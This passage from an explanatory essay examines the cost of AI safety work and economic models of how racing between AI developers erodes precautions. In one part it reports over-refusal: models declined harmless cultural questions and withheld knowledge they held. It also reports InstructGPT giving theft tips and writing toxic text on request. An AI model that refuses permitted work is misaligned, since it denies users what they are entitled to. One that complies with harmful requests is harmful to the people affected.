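The model lost about a third of its translation score and a quarter of its SQuADv2 score. The researchers recovered most of this by mixing text from GPT-3's original training data into the final stage, with eight of these examples for every training episode with human feedback. This doubled the training time. But the DROP score, measured without worked examples in the prompt, fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2.

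InstructGPT's final training run took less than 2 per cent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Leike's rough guess for the whole project, including staff and experiments, was 5 to 20 per cent of GPT-3's development cost. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. On tasks such as summarizing a document, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's.

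InstructGPT is therefore often encouraging for people who want a low alignment tax, and Ouyang and colleagues present it that way. But they had trained the model to prioritize helpfulness to the user, and it offered tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. They mostly measured the tax of making a model follow instructions, which may differ from the tax for a company that wants its model to refuse harmful ones.

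### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have looked mainly at reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax on such a model as the drop in its reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance does not drop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples and found that better safety came with larger losses of general capability.

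Capability training can also weaken safety. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found that training a model on worked reasoning can severely damage its safety. A developer that has already done safety training may therefore have to repeat it after improving the model's reasoning. The same paper lists ways to limit the harm that safety training does to reasoning, such as using safety examples with shorter reasoning or leaving the parameters that matter most for reasoning unchanged.

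The 2025 survey defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety training "inevitably" brings. That goes beyond the evidence, since researchers keep finding methods with a lower tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, concludes that they should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming an unavoidable loss. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding synthetic text to the data from which a model first learns. This improved alignment and appeared to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities, though the developers were assessing their own method. They argue, sensibly, that companies are more likely to use a technique that fits into their existing training and needs no new algorithm.

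Refusals are easier to count than lost reasoning ability. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how often models refused questions about the cultures of 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9 per cent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 per cent of the harmless ones. In some cases a model refused even though its internal probabilities matched the answers that people in the country had given, so the user could not get knowledge that the model had.

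Among 17 models of known size, the correlation between size and the gap was only 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance. Training made more difference, and in two families of models the gap widened at each successive training stage. This suggests that a developer can lower this part of the tax by changing how it trains a model, without making the model smaller.

None of these figures measures the cost in money. A drop of a few points on a mathematics test could cost a company nothing if its customers mostly summarize documents, but it could cost a lot if they are engineers who will quickly try a rival's model.

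### Capabilities that a company declines to sell

OpenAI gave up some business for safety when it began selling GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without the model's full cyber capabilities. It had classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, which calls for the strictest precautions in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full capabilities.

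Some of the customers a developer loses by refusing requests have legitimate needs. A security firm that breaks into its clients' systems to find weaknesses uses much the same techniques as a criminal, so a model that refuses the criminal will often refuse the firm. If a rival's model accepts the work, the firm can switch to it. OpenAI has tried to keep some of this business through a programme called Daybreak, under which it plans to widen access and loosen restrictions. Checking who the customers are also costs money, but probably less than turning them all away.

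OpenAI's net loss from the refusals is hard to estimate because they also protect the company. An attack carried out with Astra could bring lawsuits or new regulation, and might drive away customers outside cybersecurity. If avoiding these losses saved OpenAI more than it lost in sales, the refusals would cost it nothing overall. But most of the harm from an attack would fall on others, and this calculation leaves that harm out.

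Safety restrictions can make a product less competitive. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. As Leike acknowledged, the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may explain only part of the difference in adoption.

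### How the size of the tax affects rivals

The size of the safety tax also determines whether helping a struggling competitor makes everyone less safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning the contest is its share of the total performance. If a disaster occurs, it harms everyone and no developer receives the prize.

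In the model, a developer's safety level is

*s* = *A* × *X*<sup>α</sup> ÷ *p*<sup>θ</sup>

where *X* is the computing power it spends on safety, *p* is its performance, and *A* and α describe how productive safety spending is. The number *s* gives the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 9 means nine chances to one, or 90 per cent. The exponent θ sets how steep the trade-off is, and −θ is the elasticity of safety with respect to performance. If performance rises by 1 per cent and safety spending stays the same, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about θ per cent. A high θ means a heavy safety tax. With θ at zero, better performance does not make the system any harder to keep safe, and θ can even be negative in markets where only safe products perform well. Jensen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe.

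A hypothetical example shows the effect of θ. Suppose a strong developer has a performance of 8 and a weak one has a performance of 2, and each has odds of 9 to 1 of avoiding a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. A government then subsidizes the weak developer's computing, and the developer spends the whole subsidy on raising its performance to 8. Let α be 0.5, so doubling the safety level takes four times the computing.

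| θ | Weak developer's odds after the subsidy | Chance that neither causes a disaster | Safety computing needed to restore the old odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 81% | no extra |
| 0.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 74% | 4 times as much |
| 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 62% | 16 times as much |

The subsidy does no harm when θ = 0, but when θ = 1 it nearly doubles the chance of a disaster, from 19 to 38 per cent, unless the weak developer spends 16 times as much on safety.

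The developers are unlikely to do this, because the subsidy has also made the contest closer. Before it, the strong developer had an 80 per cent chance of winning, and giving up a tenth of its performance for safety would have lowered that chance by less than 2 percentage points. Now that both developers are at 8, the same sacrifice would lower either one's chance by 2.6 points, so both have more reason to move computing from safety to performance. When θ is low, they can keep up with each other and stay safe, but when it is high, they cut corners. Jensen and colleagues conclude that if a principal (their term for whoever sets the price of computing) has to subsidize someone when θ is high, it should be the stronger developer, whose lead lets it devote more computing to safety. When θ is low, subsidizing the stronger developer is the worse choice, because it leaves the weaker one further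 behind and pushes it to cut corners to catch up.

The advice for low θ holds only if every developer in the contest can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, subsidizing the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes cases with no safety tax. At the highest values of θ examined, subsidizing nobody was safer than any moderate subsidy. These results come from computing equilibria for many combinations of values, and the paper describes them as robust observations rather than proofs.

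In the model, when all developers are alike, cheaper computing makes disasters more likely if θ exceeds α/β, where β measures how fast performance grows with computing. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing, the threshold is 1. Helping the more careful developer can also make disasters more likely, unless it is much more careful than its rival. The rival may neglect safety to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to offset the added risk. Jensen and colleagues did not estimate θ for real systems, so a government can't use the model to determine which case it is in.

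### The dispute over human feedback

Human-feedback training, which gave OpenAI its early measurement of the safety tax, is also the best-known case in which safety and capability rose together. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, so the safety tax was negative when measured by what users want. For someone worried about the pace of AI development, this benefit has a drawback, since making models more useful also brings in money for building more capable ones.

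In early 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano defended his part in this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. His main argument was that researchers cannot work productively on harder alignment problems until they have put basic solutions into practice. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical ingredients. Working with real systems also shows which predicted failures occur.

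He considered the harm small. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. In his view, his own work on human feedback and language models between 2017 and 2020 had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also doubted that holding the method back would have gained useful time, because he expected that people would have underestimated what the models could do and then caught up abruptly, with less chance to adjust. He did not claim that all such research is beneficial, and wanted researchers to justify each project by the alignment failures it addresses.

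The main critic in the comments replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT's success had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed the success largely to a convenient chat window and to progress since GPT-3 that the public had not noticed.

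Christiano and the critic disagreed more about the effect of the investment than about its size. The critic put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought money drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up the most dangerous work three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment would.

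The InstructGPT results suggest, as the critic argued, that imitation would not have done as well. Contractors preferred the final model to one trained only by imitation about 73 per cent of the time, though this figure doesn't measure how many customers a chatbot trained by imitation would have lost. One commenter cited Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft attached to its Bing search engine in 2023, as a product that failed commercially for lack of RLHF, but that claim relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Others compared two of OpenAI's models, one trained with RLHF and one without, but noted that the underlying data might also have differed.

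The claim that others would have invented RLHF anyway is a weaker defence of Christiano's work than it looks. If they would have invented it just as soon, his work did neither harm nor good. If his work sped up its invention, both the safety research and the commercial race began earlier. Christiano accepted that timing matters, so the case for his work depends on whether safety researchers gained more from the early start than companies did, which neither side had a way to measure.

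### Safety scores that rise with capability

A capability externality is a gain in general capability that comes from research done for safety. Capability gains make safety progress harder to measure, because a more capable model may score higher on safety tests even if no one worked on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how common this is. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

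Researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of scores varies most, to reduce each model's results to one capability score. This captured about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

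| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used to study the supervision of AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognizing moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Good conversation, as a proxy for human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
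| Resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40 per cent as low. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. To improve on the benchmarks in the bottom rows of the table, it would have to counteract the trend, because more capable models agreed with users more readily and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

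Small differences in measurement can change which group a benchmark belongs to. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1 per cent on the same questions. A company that reported the Brier score could claim progress in calibration when its model had only become more accurate.

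Companies have an incentive to choose measures that make their models look safe. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a bias benchmark that includes some questions with clear answers. Its creators added these only for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Scores on the clear questions had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result. Researchers with grants for safety work face a similar temptation.

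A property can matter for safety even if it correlates highly with capabilities. A medical chatbot that repeats misconceptions is dangerous, whether the fix is a safety technique or a bigger model. But the correlation suggests that ordinary commercial development will probably improve the property anyway, so specialist safety researchers may do more good working on other problems. The study also compares different models at one point in time, so it can't show how a particular technique affects a particular model, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than those on sale today.

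### Telling a safety gain from a capability gain

A fair test of a safety technique compares its safety gain with the gain that extra capability alone would have produced. Suppose that among existing models, each 10-point increase in capability comes with a 6-point increase on a safety benchmark. A new technique raises a model's capability by 5 points and its safety score by 10. The added capability would account for 3 of the 10 safety points, so the other 7 are a real safety gain, and the 5 points of capability are the externality. A technique that raised capability by 5 points and safety by 3 would improve safety no more than using a larger model would.

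InstructGPT's published results allow a rough version of this test. On TruthfulQA in its standard format, the smallest GPT-3 model gave truthful and informative answers to 19 per cent of questions, and the largest, which is more than a hundred times larger, to 25 per cent. Human feedback raised the largest model's result by 44 points, to 69 per cent. Scale had added only 6 points, so the improvement from feedback was much more than a side effect of capability, although the amount of improvement varied with the wording of the prompt.

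The technique fails the test on toxic language. With no special instruction, InstructGPT's text was about as toxic as GPT-3's. But InstructGPT follows instructions better, including harmful ones, so when asked for offensive text it was considerably more toxic, with an average score of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

A technique can pass the test without lowering the total risk. The 5 points of capability in the invented example could let the model help with attacks it couldn't help with before, and the safety benchmark might not cover those attacks. A developer would need to test separately for dangerous abilities and consider what the extra revenue will pay for.

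### Where the premise holds

Whether safety work costs a developer anything depends largely on whether customers notice the result. They notice when a model ignores instructions or makes up facts, and they pay for one that doesn't. Preventing these failures is therefore mostly not a net cost, and companies would do a good deal of this work even if they cared only about profit. Safety changes to training data that barely affect performance also cost little, but they still take some effort, and customers may never see the benefit.

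The premise that safety puts a developer at a disadvantage holds for long testing before a release, for refusing dangerous but profitable requests, and for protection against rare disasters whose victims are mostly outsiders. A customer gets the same answers from a model whether its developer spent two weeks or two months looking for ways to misuse it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to make safety measures reduce performance less, but the disadvantage of a later release is hard to remove through better engineering.

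Systems that a company uses only for its own safety research are a partial exception. In Leike's example, automated alignment work would cost 1 per cent of a new model's development budget, and a safety tax of 1,000 per cent would raise that to only 11 per cent. Since the company isn't selling the system, it can't lose customers to a faster one. The company would still have to finish the research before the next model was ready, or delay that model.

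## Models of a single race: how rivalry lowers precaution

Running long tests and turning down business set a careful developer back, and the argument's fourth premise is that a developer that holds back alone loses out to its rivals. Economists and philosophers have built models of how much precaution rivals give up as a result. The simplest treat the whole competition as one race in which each developer decides once how careful to be. To tell how much of the danger comes from rivalry, we first need to know how much risk a developer would take without rivals.

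### Risk without rivals

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his model, a single planner with no competitors decides for everyone how many years to use advanced AI. Each year of use makes consumption grow by 10 per cent, five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

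The planner should continue as long as another year of growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. If *g* is the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, the planner stops when

δ × *v* = *g*

A typical estimate of the value of a year of life in the United States is about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000 per person. The expected loss at the start is therefore 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, which is less than the gain of 0.10, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to further consumption, so *v* rises. The planner stops when *v* reaches 10.

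How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, which economists describe with a parameter, γ. If γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of an extra dollar. *v* then rises from 6 to 10 only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the chance of extinction has reached 33 per cent. If γ = 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. The planner then stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 0.12 from the start, and the planner never uses the AI.

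Jones also considered a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or delivers its benefits safely. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that the planner would accept.

| What AI brings if it is safe | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

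With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because additional consumption soon adds little to people's well-being. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the planner is then weighing lives that could be lost against lives that could be saved.

These figures do not establish how much risk is right, because Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration and left out both safety research and the option of waiting until the danger falls. He also treated a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, which many people would reject. But the model does show that a planner who cares about everybody and is not racing anyone may still take some risk, so a developer that does the same is not necessarily racing.

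A company with no rivals would probably take more risk than Jones's planner, because much of the harm would fall on others. It may also be impatient. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: the developer's preference for earlier gains, which would remain without competitors; its disregard for the risk it imposes on others; and the contest itself.

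### A race with one winner

Many later models extend or challenge the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

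Suppose one team has a capability of 1.2 and the other 0.9, and both choose a safety level of 0.8. The stronger team wins by 0.4 to 0.1, and the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent. If the weaker team cuts its safety level to 0.4, it wins by 0.5 to 0.4, but the chance of a disaster rises to 60 per cent.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

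The range of capabilities, µ, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by being careless. If µ is 10, a team that drops all precautions gains one point in a contest where capabilities differ by up to ten, so the extra point will rarely change the result. If µ is 0.5, the same point outweighs any possible difference in capability.

Suppose that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams all know the same things, they choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε.

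- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning gives it *s* on average, and losing gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning is worth *es* more than losing. The expected gain is ε*es*/µ.
- If it wins, its AI is more likely by ε to cause a disaster. It wins with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. Setting the two equal gives

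*s* = µ/(*en*)

When µ is at least *en*, the teams choose total safety. For two teams with µ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.75 and a 25 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. Each team gains as much as before from cutting safety but is less likely to win, and only the winner's precautions matter. Lower enmity raises the safety level, and if *e* is 0.5, two teams choose total safety.

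A team with no rivals would also choose total safety, because the only drawback of precautions in this model is that they make a team less likely to win the race. All of the risk therefore comes from rivalry, whereas in Jones's model none of it does. Real developers fall between the two models, because precautions would reduce their sales even if they had no competitors.

### What the teams know about each other

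Armstrong and colleagues repeated the calculation for teams that each know their own capability *x* but nobody else's. Each team then chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with *e* = 1, that is half the team's capability. A team at the top of the range, with a capability of 1.5, chooses 0.75, the same level it would choose if it knew no team's capability, including its own. Every weaker team chooses a lower level, because it is less likely to win and so less likely to face the consequences of its own risk-taking. The more capable team always wins, and its capability is 1.0 on average, so the winner's safety level averages 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent.

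If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the two strongest. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader's level is *s*, overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and accepting defeat is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader chooses this level because the runner-up would overtake at any higher level, and a lower level would add risk for no benefit.

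If the leader's capability is 1.2, the runner-up's is 0.9 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of a disaster is 70 per cent. If the runner-up's capability were 0.2, the gap would be 1 and the leader could choose total safety. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of a disaster is about 52 per cent.

The table gives the chance of a disaster when µ = 1.5.

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
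|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that spreading true information does harm. It is less clear whether teams that know their own capability should also know their rivals'. For two bitter rivals, public knowledge is slightly more dangerous than private knowledge. When *e* is 0.5, public knowledge is safer, because a runner-up that doesn't much mind losing gives up sooner, and the leader knows this.

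The difference in risk between private and public knowledge grows when capability matters more. If µ is 3, with two teams and *e* = 1, the chance of a disaster is 15 per cent with private knowledge and 30 per cent with public knowledge. A winner with private knowledge takes big risks only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak, whereas with public knowledge the teams only need to be close in capability.

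Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this result depends on how decisive the race is. In the original model, a team with even a slightly higher score is certain to win. They instead let the chance of winning rise gradually with the lead, at a rate they call decisiveness, or *m*. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a team a 65 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it 95 per cent.

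In their model, revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, while rivals that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. In a very decisive race, the harm when rivals are close outweighs the benefit when they are far apart, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In a less decisive race, cutting corners helps less, and rivals that know they are far apart quickly become more careful. Rivals that know only their own capability can't tell whether the other is close, so they keep taking risks, which makes private knowledge more dangerous than public knowledge. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an early draft of the article, the order of the two switched at an *m* of about 6 for two rivals with high enmity. Knowing nothing remained at least as safe as public or private knowledge.

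The draft also suggests that if progress comes mainly from running known methods on more computers, whoever has the most computers will probably win, while luck plays a larger part if progress depends on new ideas. AI companies in 2026 seem to be in an awkward position on this account, because they compete largely on computing power and can see from the frequent changes at the top of public rankings that they are closely matched.

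### More rivals and more money

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability directly, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. More speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. But it leaves fewer resources for making that AI safe. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

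Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

Suppose, for example, that a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and that every firm loses 20 if there is a disaster.

| Chance that the winner's AGI causes a disaster | Expected payoff from winning | Expected payoff from losing | Advantage of winning |
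|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 − 4 = 4 | −4 | 8 |
| 40% | 6 − 8 = −2 | −8 | 6 |

Winning has a negative expected value once the chance of a disaster exceeds one third. If new entrants raise that chance from 20 to 40 per cent, each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if somebody is going to build it, each firm still does better by winning than by losing. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect the firms anyway, "so, they may as well participate".

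This could explain why the heads of some AI companies warn of catastrophe, call for regulation and still invest billions in development. Rules that slowed everyone down would relieve their companies of the pressure to keep up. Another possible explanation is that these executives believe their rivals are more careless.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes a disaster less likely when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend enough of the money on safety, but more likely when there are more. A plausible reason is that the money changes what a firm can expect if it stays in the race without hurrying. When AGI is worth having on average, more money brings it sooner, so a firm that proceeds carefully can expect to gain more. When AGI is not worth having on average, more money only brings the bad outcome closer, and winning becomes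 more urgent.

Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In the paper's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if anyone loosens them past some unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The danger therefore depends only on the least careful player. Stricter players can relax to that player's level without adding to the risk, so in equilibrium all of them choose the same level. The player that most wants to win alone determines how strict that level can be.

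A single player has no reason to take any risk. Adding a second player creates one, but adding more weakens it. Suppose that the gain from winning is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and that each player's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its technology. In the most careful equilibrium, two players stop loosening their restrictions when loosening them by another 1 per cent would lower the chance of survival by about 0.024 per cent. Five players stop at 0.016 per cent and ten at 0.009 per cent, so larger groups are more careful. Under Polborn's formula, the risk is greatest with two players whenever the most reckless player values winning less than avoiding a catastrophe.

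Polborn disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues because they make different assumptions about how much a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning a crowded race. In Polborn's contest, a player with many rivals is unlikely to win by being slightly less careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know nothing about capabilities, the same cut improves a team's chances equally however many rivals it has. But even in their model, adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of a disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because the winner is less likely to have low capability.

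The claim that more competitors always mean more danger is therefore not well supported. In all the models, though, having a rival is more dangerous than having none.

### Whether fear of a disaster is enough

One objection to all these models is that a developer that fears a disaster enough shouldn't cut safety, because it would suffer too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that racing to AGI is against a contestant's own interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race.

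In some models, however, fear of a disaster does not deter firms from racing. If the cost of a disaster doubles from 20 to 40 in the earlier invented example, with a 40 per cent chance of a disaster, the winner's expected payoff falls from −2 to −10 and the loser's from −8 to −16. Winning is still better by 6, because a disaster harms the winner and the loser equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains the same result for the decision of when to deploy a system, and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter the race.

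The harm from a disaster cancels out of the comparison only if the risk is the same whoever wins. Suppose the prize is worth 10, the rival's AGI would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the firm can overtake only by accepting a 40 per cent chance. If the harm from a disaster is 20, overtaking is worth −2 and losing is worth −4, so the firm overtakes. If the harm is 40, overtaking is worth −10 and losing is worth −8, so the firm does better to let its rival win. The firm's choice changes when the harm reaches 30, three times the prize.

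More generally, let *V* be the prize, *D* the cost of a disaster, *p* the risk if the firm overtakes and *q* the risk if it doesn't. Overtaking pays only if

(1 − *p*)*V* > (*p* − *q*)*D*

The objection is therefore partly right. A firm that fears a disaster has good reason not to be more careless than its rival. But if its rival is already just as careless, *p* − *q* is zero and the fear has no effect.

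In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, fear of a disaster is already part of *e*, which measures how bad losing would be relative to a disaster. If a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing, *e* is 0.1. At that value, with two teams and µ = 1.5, the teams choose total safety if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance of a disaster is 6.5 per cent if both teams know both capabilities, and 18 per cent if each knows only its own. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes risks because, if it were more careful, it could lose to an even weaker team that took more risks.

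Polborn uses the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, to illustrate the limits of fear as a restraint. In 1942 its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled at first thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. A player who held that view would gain nothing from winning and so have no reason to loosen its restrictions. But any player with even a slight wish to win would match its most reckless rival, since the danger would exist anyway. If a small advantage nearly guarantees victory, all such players abandon every restriction they can.

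Compton later said he would stop the project if the chance of disaster were more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn thinks nobody could have known the risk so precisely, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right theory. A later hydrogen bomb test produced an explosion two and a half times as large as its designers had calculated, because they had overlooked how one of the fuel's ingredients would react. Fear of a disaster protects people only if they estimate its probability reasonably well.

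### Changing the assumptions

A race with a single prize is a poor description of the AI industry so far. Companies with the second- or third-best model still earn billions of dollars, so losing first place would hurt them much less than a disaster would. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, *e* is low, which makes the race safer. The value of *e* would be higher if executives believed that the first company to automate its own research would leave the others behind for good. Sharing the prize doesn't remove the problem, however. Polborn points out that his model applies equally well if players compete for shares of a benefit, and they are still reckless if a small advantage brings a much larger share.

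In these models, everyone also chooses at the same time, without seeing what the others do. If Polborn's players moved one after another, they would settle on the most careful equilibrium available, because the first could choose carefully and the others would have no reason to deviate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that a firm can benefit from committing to slower and safer development, provided its competitors believe the commitment. The competitors then slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. Modeling firms that watch and respond to each other for years requires a different kind of game.

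Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but when capabilities are public, only the runner-up's enmity matters. The leader's safety level depends on when the runner-up would give up, and equals Δ/*e*, the capability gap divided by the runner-up's enmity. If the gap is 0.3 and the runner-up's enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3. If the runner-up's enmity is 0.4, the level rises to 0.75, and if it is 0.3, the leader can choose total safety, however much it dislikes its rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe, gives a similar result. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

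Another assumption is that the loser suffers fully from the winner's disaster. If a failed AI harmed only the team that built it, a loser would get 1 − *e* whether or not the winner's AI was safe, and the no-information formula would become *s* = (1 − *e*) + µ/*n*. With five teams, µ = 1.5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of a disaster would fall from 40 to 20 per cent. A shared danger can make teams less careful than one each faces separately, because they have more reason to take risks to avoid losing when a careless winner could harm them too.

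Finally, the original model counts only the winner's precautions, although the loser's AI could also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the overall danger depend on both teams' precautions, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the risk grows. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and each team relies on the other's precautions and so takes fewer of its own. For two teams that know nothing, with µ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, giving the loser half the weight lowers the safety level from 0.75 to 0.375 and raises the chance of a disaster from 25 to 62.5 per cent. Several companies now run models of similar capability, so this version probably describes them better than one in which only the winner can do harm.

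## Models of rivalry over time: when firms slow down on their own

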